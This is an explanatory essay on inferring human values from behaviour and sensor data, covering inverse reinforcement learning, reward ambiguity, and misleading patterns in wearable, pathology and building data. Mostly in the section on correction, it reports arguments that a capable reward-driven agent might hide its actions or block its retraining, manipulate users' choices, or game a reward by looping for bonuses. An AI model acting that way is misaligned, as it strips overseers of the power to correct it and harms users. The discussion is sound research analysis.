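Models trained on old books give a rough idea of how much text a basic moral vocabulary requires. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, around 2 percent as much text as the largest published training sets in 2024. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), people guessed whether Talkie would call various contested situations good, bad or neither, and why. Its verdicts were evidently coherent enough for the game, though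 it struggled to stay coherent in long conversations. Compared with people who played with a modern model, those who played with Talkie became less inclined to think that the past was more moral than the present, so its verdicts may not have been very appealing. Talkie had also gone through post-training for conversation, and it was trained only on text.

Replacing text with sensor data may do more harm to a model's values, and to its language ability, than adding sensor data to the text. A developer who adds 90 trillion tokens of sensor readings to 10 trillion tokens of text cuts the share of text to 10 percent but keeps every sentence about right and wrong. To find out whether values depend on the share of text or the total amount, researchers could train models with different amounts of both kinds of data and give them all the same post-training. They could then test separately what the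 models know about human values, what they do in situations the post-training examples don't cover, and how many examples it takes to change them.

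## Can human values be inferred from behaviour and body measurements?

Behaviour and body measurements contain a lot of evidence about what people want, but interpreting it requires assumptions about how people's actions differ from what they want. Sensor data could show that a woman smokes every morning, but even a perfect record of her smoking wouldn't show whether she wants to smoke or wishes she could stop. Text often helps, because people write about their regrets. A developer who trains a model on less text has to get those assumptions from somewhere else.

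### Working backwards from actions to goals

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high total score under a given reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, sets out three methods for doing this.

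Driving became a popular test case because drivers balance many aims at once and would struggle to write down how. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

A computer can estimate how much a driver cares about each feature of the current situation, such as speed or the distance to the next car. It proposes a weight for each feature, works out how a driver with those weights would drive, compares the result with the real driving, and adjusts the weights. Arora and Doshi (2021) suggest learning a typical driver's preferences for safety and speed from recorded paths of cars merging onto a freeway, which doesn't require the drivers to explain anything.

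Real people don't always pick their best option, so many methods allow for random error. Suppose a woman's phone shows that she walks to the station through a park on 80 percent of mornings and along a main road on the rest. A standard model of her choice is:

probability of park = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

d is how much more the park is worth to her, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 1, the 80 percent implies d is ln 4, or 1.39. If β is 0.1, d is 13.9. The same walks fit both a mild preference that she follows reliably and a strong one that she often fails to follow. Researchers usually handle this ambiguity by fixing β in advance.

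### Many reward functions, one behaviour

Now suppose she walks through the park every morning and never makes a mistake. She might like trees, dislike traffic, or enjoy the longer walk. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, because every route is then equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They proposed preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero reward, but they offered it as a heuristic, and it isn't guaranteed to find her real reasons.

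*Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes one large family of equivalent rewards exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) writes the rule as:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and R′ is the new reward. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now.

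Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 at home and at the station, −10 in the park and 20 on the main road.

| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −6 |
| Park to station | 0 | 0 + 0 − (−10) = 10 |
| Home to main road | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 19 |
| Main road to station | 0 | 0 + 0 − 20 = −20 |

Under the original reward, the park route is worth 3 and the road route 1. Under the new one, the park route is worth −6 + 0.9 × 10, which is still 3, and the road route is worth 19 − 0.9 × 20, which is still 1. She makes the same choice, although someone reading the new rewards one step at a time would think she disliked parks.

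The potential cancels because she gains it on arriving in a place and loses it on leaving. Course slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, a walk that ends where it began must earn no net bonus. Bonuses that don't cancel can make behaviour worse. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in loops instead, because each loop earned the bonus again.

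This kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the shaped reward leads to the same behaviour as the original even if someone closes a path or builds a new one. Another kind, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls S′-redistribution, causes more trouble. Suppose the woman also stops at a bakery that has her favourite loaf half the time. She may value the loaf at 10 and a visit without it at nothing, or she may like chatting to the baker and value every visit at 5, whether or not there is bread. Either way, a visit is worth 5 on average, so her behaviour looks the same. But if the bakery stops making the loaf, she stops coming in the first case and keeps coming in the second.

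An observer can often settle such questions by watching people in more varied circumstances, as long as those people always act in their own best interests. For some purposes, the answer doesn't matter. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if it doesn't identify those standards. A car can therefore copy a careful driver without a model of why she is careful. Identifying the standards matters more when the machine has to outperform the person or act in situations the person never faced.

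### Separating wants from mistakes

The woman in the earlier heart-rate example ran for her train and missed it. An observer who assumes that people always achieve what they want would conclude that she wanted to miss it. To avoid this conclusion, the observer needs a theory of both what she wants and how she can fail to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the missing part a planner. It is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and lapses. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the behaviour, then p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For the smoker, these explanations all fit:

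| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To smoke | She does what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She smokes whatever she wants |
| Not to smoke | She reliably does the opposite of what she wants |
| Mostly to be healthy, but also nicotine | She gives in when she is tired or stressed |

More recordings can't show which reward function a person has. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the problem remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner (a rule for turning a reward function into actions) that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This could have serious consequences for an AI system that acts on its best guess. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function compatible with the evidence.

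When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Here, that preference would favour the useless explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. The explanation "she smokes whatever she wants" needs little more than a program for her behaviour. The realistic explanation in the last row needs a much longer program, because it has to specify how tiredness and stress affect her, and by how much. Real biases involve many such details. For example, when people think about the last digits of their social security number, it changes how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

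The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. A second part of the argument relies on much weaker assumptions. If you take any realistic explanation and reverse both what the person wants and the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. Even if realistic explanations turned out to be short, simplicity couldn't distinguish them from their reversed versions.

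Body measurements run into a similar problem. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, though he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. In this hand the two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If she were wearing a smartwatch, a jump in her pulse as Bob turned over his cards would suggest that she cared about the result, but it wouldn't show which result she wanted.

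Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of Alice's reasoning might settle the question, such as whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Learning those details would require knowing what the signals in her brain represent, so the grounding problem arises again.

People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions. For example, people might assume that others usually get roughly what they want, or that someone who looks upset after a choice probably regrets it. A few assumptions like these could rule out most of the absurd explanations, and the researchers hope that a small set would be enough. Their result is therefore a strong argument against learning values from recordings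 alone, but a weak one against learning them from recordings combined with such assumptions.

### What people leave intact

Some of that help comes from assuming that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) uses the example of a house of cards. You can tell that you shouldn't knock it down, even if nobody says so, because whoever built it must have cared about it.

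Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. A robot arrives in a room where a woman called Alice has been living, and she tells it to go to a purple door. The shortest path goes through a vase. Alice hasn't mentioned the vase, but it is still in one piece. The algorithm considers various reward functions Alice might have, simulates the pasts that could have led to the room as it is now, and picks the reward function that makes the present state most likely:

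θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

θ stands for the weights in Alice's reward function, s₀ is the state of the room when the robot arrives, and argmax means the value of θ that makes the expression largest. As a rough illustration, suppose Alice has crossed the room five times and half the convenient paths go through the vase. If she didn't care about it, it would have survived with probability (½)⁵, or about 3 percent. If she cared a lot, it would almost certainly have survived. The intact vase therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about 32, which would turn an even chance into about 97 percent.

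Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms against two methods that discourage a robot from changing things.

| Situation | What the algorithm inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact vase in the way | Alice dislikes broken vases | Robot walks around it |
| Two apples in a basket, and no instructions | Alice wants apples in the basket | Robot harvests more |
| A toy train still running and one battery gone | Alice wants the train running | Robot supplies the other battery |
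| A vase Alice never had reason to pass | Almost nothing about vases | Robot breaks it |

With the methods that discourage change, the robot protected the vase in the last case. But it didn't harvest any apples, and it let the train run down when its instructions mentioned only the door. The algorithm could infer that some changes are welcome, but it also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because using up a battery to run a train looks nearly the same as trying to get rid of it. This didn't matter in the test, but it could matter if a robot were choosing what to buy.

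The far-away vase is the most instructive failure. If Alice never had a chance to break something, its survival is no evidence that she values it. The algorithm did protect this vase when it wasn't given Alice's starting position, because its calculation then included pasts in which she could have broken it. A similar problem applies to things nobody maintains. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the algorithm wouldn't infer this because they didn't put it there.

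The tests made the problem much easier than it would be for a model trained on sensor data. The robot already had a model of how its world worked, and researchers had chosen features such as the number of broken vases. Without a good model of the world, a robot can't distinguish what people did from what would have happened anyway. If its model didn't include snow, it might conclude that someone had worked hard to make the garden white. The tests also used grids small enough for a computer to simulate every possible past. The follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, uses learned features to extend the method beyond such grids.

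Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to this algorithm. The algorithm assumes that Alice picks good actions more often than bad ones, and its conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. For example, suppose sensors in thousands of flats show that some tenants keep their heating at 16 degrees. They might like the cold, or they might be unable to afford more heating. A model that includes heating bills and incomes can tell these cases apart, but one that leaves them out will wrongly infer that the poorer tenants prefer the cold.

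### Asking people

The obvious way to find out whether someone likes the cold is to ask. Self-reports are especially useful because people can describe their mistakes as well as what they want. When a smoker says "I keep meaning to quit", that is evidence that her behaviour departs from her goals, which her behaviour alone couldn't show.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with what it has inferred, and ask her which to follow. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a version in which the person doesn't need to answer questions. An agent carries out a series of tasks for her, and whenever it does something surprising, she demonstrates what she would have done. The aim is to surprise her on as few tasks as possible. Each correction helps with later tasks, so she doesn't have to foresee every situation.

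Using speech and feedback still requires assumptions about how far to believe them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. Some people also changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A smoker may say that she wants to quit because she thinks her doctor expects her to say so. Still, it is usually safer to assume that people are often right about their own regrets than that everything they do is deliberate.

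A model that has learned about human values from writing could make these judgements with far less feedback than a model trained on sensor data, which would have to learn from its users what regret is. The model trained on writing would already have read many accounts of people failing to do what they meant to.

### Rolling through a stop sign

Suppose a camera and a speed sensor at a quiet junction show that most drivers slow to walking pace at a stop sign and then roll through. A model trained on the recordings can predict very well what the next car will do, but it is harder to work out what the drivers value.

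| Explanation | What the recording supports | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The same cars roll through in much the same way each day | Whether those drivers keep doing it after workers remove the sign or change the layout |
| Rule | Drivers slow down, which would fit a rule to slow as well as a rule to stop | The traffic code, and whether drivers stop fully when a police car is in view |
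| Haste | Rolling saves a few seconds | Whether the same driver rolls faster when she is late for work |
| Approval | Nothing directly | Whether drivers think rolling is acceptable, and how they react when someone else does it |

More sensors would help with the first three rows. With enough cameras, a model could compare how the same driver behaves on different days, with and without a police car nearby. If drivers stop fully whenever they see one, they probably know the rule and expect a penalty. They might still think the rule is silly, or think it is good but be too lazy to follow it. Many drivers probably roll through stop signs themselves but would be angry if someone did it outside their child's school.

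Treating the drivers as rational implies that they care strangely little about avoiding a crash. Suppose rolling through saves three seconds and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash. A driver who weighed these correctly and still rolled through would value avoiding the crash at less than 300,000 seconds of her time, or about three and a half days. Most drivers would give up far more than that. More likely, they underestimate the risk or don't think about it at all. Interviews could test this, as could an experiment that told drivers the real risk. If they then started to stop, rolling through was at least partly a mistake.

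A self-driving car that imitates the recordings will roll through too. If its developers also treat common behaviour as approved behaviour, it might roll through outside the school. To do better, it needs the traffic code and some idea of what people think of drivers who break it. Both are much easier to find in text than in speed readings.

### Measurements used as goals

A developer could choose a measurement and train an agent to improve it, instead of inferring what people want from sensor data. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues for something close to this. David Silver led much of the work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. They expect AI agents to learn mostly from their own experience, in long streams of action and observation, and much less from human data.

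Silver and Sutton object that in current training, people usually judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert might mark down a good exercise plan because it looks odd, and the agent would then never learn that it works. They want rewards to come from the environment, and call these grounded rewards. A health assistant could be rewarded for changes in resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor for exam results. Human reports also count as grounded if they describe a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good or a headache went away.

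A fixed measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so they propose a reward function that adapts to each user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single score. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust that combination based on the user's feedback. The system would have two levels, with the user's satisfaction as the overall goal and the measurements as a detailed guide to reaching it.

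Suppose the initial reward for a user is:

reward = thousands of steps a day − 0.5 × resting heart rate

She starts with 6,000 steps and a heart rate of 72, for a reward of −30. A running plan would bring her to 9,000 steps and 66 beats a minute, for a reward of −24. A drug that slows the heart would leave her tired, with 5,000 steps and 54 beats a minute, for a reward of −22. The agent recommends the drug. She complains that she feels terrible, so the system cuts the weight on heart rate from 0.5 to 0.1. The running plan now scores 2.4 and the drug −0.4, so the agent recommends the running plan instead.

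Her feedback corrected the goal here because she noticed the problem, connected it with the drug, and was free to complain. If the drug had damaged her kidneys over ten years without making her tired, she might have said she was delighted with it.

### Would correction keep working?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who specialises in reinforcement-learning agents, thinks the proposal would fail catastrophically if the agents became capable enough. A powerful agent that pursued a fitness reward without limit might do best by forcing its user to exercise forever under threat of death. Adding sleep to the reward or banning signs of distress would only change which extreme plan scored highest. In his view, user feedback can't solve this by adjusting the weights, because some disastrous plan would score highest under every combination of these measurements.

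Byrnes accepts that developers can usually correct a badly behaved agent today by changing the reward and training again. But an agent that plans well in the real world would foresee the correction. If a new reward would interfere with its current goal, the agent has a reason to hide what it is doing or stop people from retraining it. He expects this cycle of correction to work well, and make a lot of money, until it suddenly fails.

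Byrnes also argues that an agent without social drives can watch a man queue for ice cream and learn what he wants and how queues work, without gaining any reason to respect the queue. He thinks most people have such reasons because the brain's reward system makes fitting in and caring about others feel good. Today's language models get much of their decent behaviour by imitating people who have those drives. An agent that learned nearly everything from grounded rewards would have neither the drives nor the imitated behaviour, so it would understand people's wishes in detail but treat them as facts to plan around.

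Silver and Sutton's best reply is that their agent's measurements serve the user's satisfaction, so the reward can change as soon as people show concern, long before the agent pursues any one measurement to an extreme. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. An agent that learns continually could also notice that it is upsetting people and adapt, which a fixed system can't do. And because real-world experience takes time (a drug trial can't finish overnight), they think it may naturally limit how fast such agents improve. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

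This is a good answer to the forced-exercise example, at least for an agent that people can still overrule. The user would object on the first day, and the reward would change. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes's point about foresight, because it assumes that the agent doesn't block or alter the feedback. Making satisfaction the overall goal could also add a problem, since an agent can raise satisfaction by changing the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a mild version, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they love the product. They argue that if people are imperfectly rational, an agent that maximises the reward it infers for them can gain by taking control of their choices.

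The disagreement is mostly about whether people can keep correcting an agent that is better at planning than they are. Neither side offers an experiment that would settle it. Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. It is weaker for a health assistant built on a language model, which could use what it learned from text to infer the unstated parts of a request to "improve my fitness". Byrnes thinks that a safe reward function probably exists, since some very capable people are kind, but that nobody knows how to write one.

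Developers could reduce the danger by rewarding the agent only for results over the next hour or so, which would give it little reason to plan ways to get around its users. But they would lose the months-long planning that made a grounded health assistant attractive.

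## Which misleading patterns does sensor data contain?

Many of the patterns in sensor data come from the collection process rather than from what the sensor measures. Scanners leave recognizable traces in images, people with depression wear their watches less, and thermostats hide the effect of heating on a room. A model trained to predict readings can use these patterns as easily as any others. Such a pattern is a spurious regularity if it predicts well in the training data but fails when conditions change, because it doesn't reflect the cause.

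### How a model comes to rely on the wrong clue

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 slides of stained tissue. The first treats mostly cancer patients, so 900 of its slides show cancer, and its scanner makes every slide slightly pink. The second does routine screening, and only 100 of its slides show cancer. A model that labels every pink slide as cancer and every other slide as cancer-free is right 90 percent of the time without recognising cancer cells. A model that does recognise them can still lower its loss by using the colour, which helps when the cells are hard to judge. At a third hospital with a pink scanner, where 10 percent of slides show cancer, the colour rule is right only 10 percent of the time.

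Ten times as many slides from the first two hospitals wouldn't help. The link between colour and cancer is a real feature of their data, so it doesn't average out as random errors do, and a larger sample only makes the model more confident in it.

Adding hospitals helps only if it breaks the link between hospital and diagnosis. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, has slides from more than 140 institutions. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in the archive stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that learns to recognise where a slide came from can use that to guess the diagnosis.

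### Scanner and hospital signatures

Pathology models learn to recognise which hospital a slide came from. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 models pretrained on tissue images. A simple classifier using a model's representation of a small square of tissue could identify the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91 to 100 percent, and could tell tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 93 to 99 percent.

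A model can contain both kinds of information and still be useful, so Grisi and colleagues measured which one has more influence on how the model groups images. For each image, they compared two average distances:

margin = (d_hospital − d_tissue) / (d_hospital + d_tissue)

Here d_tissue is the distance to the five nearest images of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and d_hospital is the distance to the five nearest images of the other tissue type from the same hospital. If these distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means the hospital affects the distances more than the tissue type does.

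The best models had a median margin of only 0.20, and seven of the 20 had a negative median. In the worst model, the hospital mattered more for 99 percent of images. A general image model, pretrained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the pathology models, though it was slightly worse at recognising tumours. Specialised pretraining may therefore teach a model hospital signatures along with tissue.

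These signatures can affect diagnoses. When the researchers deliberately linked hospital to diagnosis in a classifier's training data, models with lower margins lost more accuracy. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced errors in classifying cancer type to images of other cancers from the same hospital. Differences in staining between laboratories are one source of these signatures. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that optics, focus, compression and colour processing can also change how a model represents the same glass slide.

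Some evidence suggests that larger training sets help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 pathology models in which robustness rose with the amount of training data (correlation 0.69), though no model was fully robust. Larger collections probably come from more places, so the correlation may reflect the variety of the data more than the amount.

### Drift and placement

A device can also become misleading as it ages. A thermometer in a cold store might drift upward by 0.01 degrees each week. After two years it would read about a degree too high, and a model trained on its readings would learn that the store is slowly warming. If a technician recalibrates it every second January, the model would also learn that the store suddenly cools in those months. A thousand thermometers of the same make might all drift in the same direction, so their agreement would be weak evidence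 that the warming is real. Readings from a different type of thermometer would be more informative.

Nobody seems to have measured how badly drift misleads pretrained sensor models. The pathology studies compare different scanners, not the same scanner over several years.

A sensor's position causes a similar problem. An accelerometer at rest measures gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so its three readings depend on which way it points. When a woman lays her palm flat on a table, her watch reads +9.8 on the axis through its face if she wears it on the back of her wrist, and −9.8 if she wears it on the inside. If nurses tend to wear watches on the inside and often work nights, a model could learn to associate the minus sign with night shifts.

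A developer could remove the effect of orientation by combining the three readings into one magnitude, which is 9.8 either way. But models of movement do better with all three axes, as the *Inertia-1* comparison found, because direction also helps to distinguish one movement from another.

Cai and colleagues argue that shifts caused by placement and body shape have no analogue in text or image data. The scanner results suggest that this claim is too strong for images, because the equipment also changes the data. Placement may also be less of an obstacle than they fear, since the models Xu and colleagues tested in *Inertia-1* improved consistently when given data from several positions at once. That result is weaker evidence for cases where someone moves a device and the model has no information about the move.

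### Gaps that occur for a reason

Wearable records have many gaps. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million day-long records and found that none was complete. On average, 49 percent of the data was missing, even after the researchers discarded days with more than 80 percent missing. Gaps appear when sensors switch off to save power, people take their watches off, or software deletes impossible readings.

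Filling gaps in sensor data with estimates may teach a model patterns produced by the estimation method. The *LSM-2* team instead marked real gaps as missing and scored the model only on recorded readings that the team had deliberately hidden. This avoids inventing data, but it can't recover what happened during a gap, and people don't take their watches off at random.

*Population differences in wearable device wear time* describes about 11,000 Fitbit users in an American research programme. Wear time rose with age, income and education, and fell with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Many studies keep only days with at least ten hours of wear. That rule excluded 74.4 percent of days for people with major depression, compared with 20.9 percent for the control group. If a developer starts with 1,000 days from each group, 256 remain for people with depression and 791 for the control group.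 The remaining days may also be the better ones, if people with depression wear their watches less when they feel worst.

Gaps in sensor data can be more or less common during illness, depending on the condition. In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, patients had fewer gaps when they had symptoms. Activity data was missing 11.4 percent of the time in those periods, compared with 15.1 percent when their mood was stable. Daily mood ratings were missing 7.8 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent. A model that had learned from people with depression to treat gaps as a sign of illness would misinterpret these patients' data. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a review, found that few studies model the gaps explicitly.

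Many people never enter the data. The *LSM-2* training set included 37,352 men and 23,041 women. *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* reports that researchers have used wearables mostly in high-income settings. It describes giving smartwatches to 300 women in informal settlements in Kampala for five days, but missing data was still a substantial problem. A developer who tried to infer what people want from the usual wearable records would learn mostly about healthy, well-off people.

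### The thermostat that hides its own effect

Automatic control can hide a cause completely, even when every sensor is accurate and no data is missing. Suppose each kilowatt of heating keeps a room 5 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be:

room temperature = outdoor temperature + 5 × heating power

A thermostat adjusts the heating to keep the room at 20 degrees. Small disturbances, such as a boiling kettle, move the temperature by a tenth of a degree. The records cover two days at each outdoor temperature.

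| Outdoor temperature | Heating power | Room temperature on the two days |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 kW | 19.9° and 20.1° |
| 5° | 3 kW | 19.9° and 20.1° |
| 10° | 2 kW | 19.9° and 20.1° |
| 15° | 1 kW | 19.9° and 20.1° |

If the boiler stuck at 2 kilowatts on a freezing day, the room would fall to 10 degrees. Yet the correlation between heating and room temperature is zero, because the room averages 20 degrees at every level of heating. The correlation between heating and outdoor temperature is −1. Someone who judged by correlations alone would conclude that the heating affects the weather or the weather affects the heating, and that neither affects the room.

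Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a similar controller for a million time steps. The controller's action had a correlation of −0.999 with the outside disturbance but only 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, with the variable it controlled. Kennaway stresses that more data doesn't change this, because a good controller removes the correlation. Cruise control regulates a car's speed in the same way, and the body regulates its own temperature, so some wearable data will have this problem too.

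Real heating control is imperfect, and its small errors can reveal how much the heating warms the room. Suppose the boiler delivers only 3.9 kilowatts on one of the freezing days, and the room averages 19.5 degrees. That is half a degree cooler than on a day at 4 kilowatts, with 0.1 kilowatts less heating, which gives the right answer of 5 degrees per kilowatt. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a blog post, shows that ordinary regression recovers the true effects in this way, as long as control isn't perfect and the records include both the heating and the outdoor temperature.

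The method fails if the thermostat responds to something that nobody recorded. If an open window would cool the room by 2 degrees, the thermostat adds 0.4 kilowatts and the room stays at 20. A comparison with another day at the same outdoor temperature then suggests that 0.4 kilowatts of heating has no effect on the room's temperature. A window sensor would solve this case, but visitors, curtains or an oven could cause the same problem.

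### Tests on buildings

Neural networks have made this mistake with a real building. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) describes a standard network that predicted room temperatures over three days with an average error of 1.27 degrees, compared with 1.79 for a simple physical model. But its forecasts hardly changed when the researchers switched the planned heating to cooling or turned it off. It sometimes predicted a lower temperature with heating than with cooling. Several controllers had run the building, but all aimed to keep the rooms comfortable. The researchers suspect that this, together with large east-facing windows, let the network predict the temperature from outside conditions alone.

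Time-series foundation models can fail in the same way. Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, tested Chronos-2, the Amazon forecasting model, on simulated houses with heat pumps. They gave it several heating plans for the same house and weather, then compared its predictions with what the simulated house did:

gain = Σ(predicted difference × actual difference) / Σ(actual difference)²

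Each difference is measured from the average across the plans. If one plan would leave the room 1.5 degrees above that average and another 1.5 degrees below it, but the model predicts 0.15 degrees above and below, the gain is 0.1. A gain of 1 means the model predicts the right size of effect.

Chronos-2 barely reacted to changed heating when given records from a normal controller. Extending the records from one day to 21 made its ordinary forecasts more accurate but didn't improve the gain. When the researchers varied the heating at random, the gain rose with the size of the changes and the length of the record, and approached 1 with the largest changes over 21 days. The largest changes were 24-degree swings in the set temperature of the heating water, which few residents would tolerate for three weeks.

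A simple linear model recovered a good part of the effect from the same normal records, so those records contained some evidence that Chronos-2 didn't use. Results from a real house in Norway are harder to interpret. The forecasts did respond to changed heating when the model had a longer record, but the house ran only once, so there is no second run with different heating to show whether the response was the right size.

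Adding more buildings doesn't necessarily help either. *BuilDyn* (Koch, Krug and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if a simulated room would get warmer or cooler at various heating levels. A model trained on a year of thermostat-controlled data from that building was right 76 percent of the time, and one trained on data in which the heating repeatedly rose and fell was right 96 percent of the time. A third model, trained on many thermostat-controlled buildings, was right 54 percent of the time. It was at a disadvantage because it was a general model, and the main test covered a single winter night, but the extra buildings evidently didn't make up for the lack of varied heating.

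### When a fleet supplies its own training data

The problem gets worse when a model controls the devices that produce its next training set. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 pumps, and 1,000 of them vibrate strongly. Without repairs, 300 of those 1,000 and 90 of the other 9,000 would fail within a month. A model learns this from old records, and the company replaces all 1,000 strongly vibrating pumps before any of them fail.

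In the new records, none of the 1,000 cases of strong vibration is followed by failure, while 1 percent of the quiet pumps fail. If the company trains the next model on vibration and failures alone, the model will learn that vibrating pumps are less likely to fail. The company then stops replacing vibrating pumps, and 300 of them fail. Records from ten times as many pumps under the original replacement policy would contain the same false pattern.

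Recording the replacements prevents this mistake, because a model can then learn that crews replaced the vibrating pumps before they could fail. But the new records contain no vibrating pumps that were left alone, so nobody can tell from them that 700 of the replacements were unnecessary. To find out, the company could leave 50 randomly chosen vibrating pumps in place, and about 15 of them would fail. Those failures might be acceptable in garden fountains but not in aircraft.

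Feedback can also produce useful variety. Amria and colleagues let Chronos-2 plan the heating in simulated houses, and it did surprisingly well even when it started from normal records. They suspect, but haven't tested, that the model's own choices added enough variation to the record to reveal the effect of heating. A fleet that tries different actions may therefore have a better chance of correcting some of its own errors than one that always takes the action its model already favours.

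### What the remedies miss

Developers have several ways to reduce these problems, and each leaves a different gap.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on unseen devices and sites | Signatures of particular scanners or hospitals | Patterns common to every site, such as the effect of thermostats |
| Recording actions and settings | Effects that imperfect control leaves visible | Unrecorded events that a controller responded to, and actions nobody took |
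| Planned interventions | The effects of whatever the experimenter varies | Effects of anything held fixed, or too dangerous to vary |
| Balancing sources | Known links between a source and a label | Links that nobody has identified |

Planned interventions give the best evidence about causes, but they can be uncomfortable, expensive or unsafe. *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) reduces the amount of intervention needed. It first learns how a building behaves without heating from periods when the heating is off. It then compares pairs of runs with the same weather and occupants but different heating, and needs only one to three days of them. These pairs would be harder to get in a real building, because the same weather can be repeated exactly only in a simulator. Amria and colleagues found that Chronos-2 also improved when trained on data from other houses where the heating was deliberately varied.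 It still underestimated the effect of heating in a new house unless that house's own heating had varied.

Developers can balance image sources by scanning the same tissue under many conditions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses slides of 46 tissue types, with every combination of 13 staining methods and seven scanners. Training rewards a model for representing the same spot similarly under different conditions. On an index where 1 means that tissue always outweighs hospital in a model's representations, the lowest-scoring of seven models rose from 0.47 to 0.84 and the highest-scoring from 0.86 to 0.91. The researchers also used this index to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated those scores. But all seven models also improved on average across 38 separate cancer classification tasks, so that choice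 doesn't explain the whole gain.

The method needs matched scans and corrects only for the conditions that vary between them, so differences between the hospitals' patients remain. Grisi and colleagues' margin can likewise detect only a source of bias that someone has labelled. A hospital label also combines the effects of scanner, staining and tissue preparation, so a poor score doesn't show which of them to fix.

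### Is human text any better?

Text also has many misleading patterns. People write more about plane crashes than safe landings and copy one another's mistakes, and some languages and communities have very little written material. A language model can also learn to associate features of a source, such as a newspaper's house style, with the opinions that usually appear there, and training on more text from the same newspaper wouldn't fix that.

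But text often includes the context that a sensor log leaves out. A caretaker's note that the boiler was under repair explains why a room was cold, and a patient's message that her watch strap caused a rash explains a gap in its readings. An ordinary heating manual says that turning up the heating warms the room, a relationship that Chronos-2 failed to detect in three weeks of normal records.

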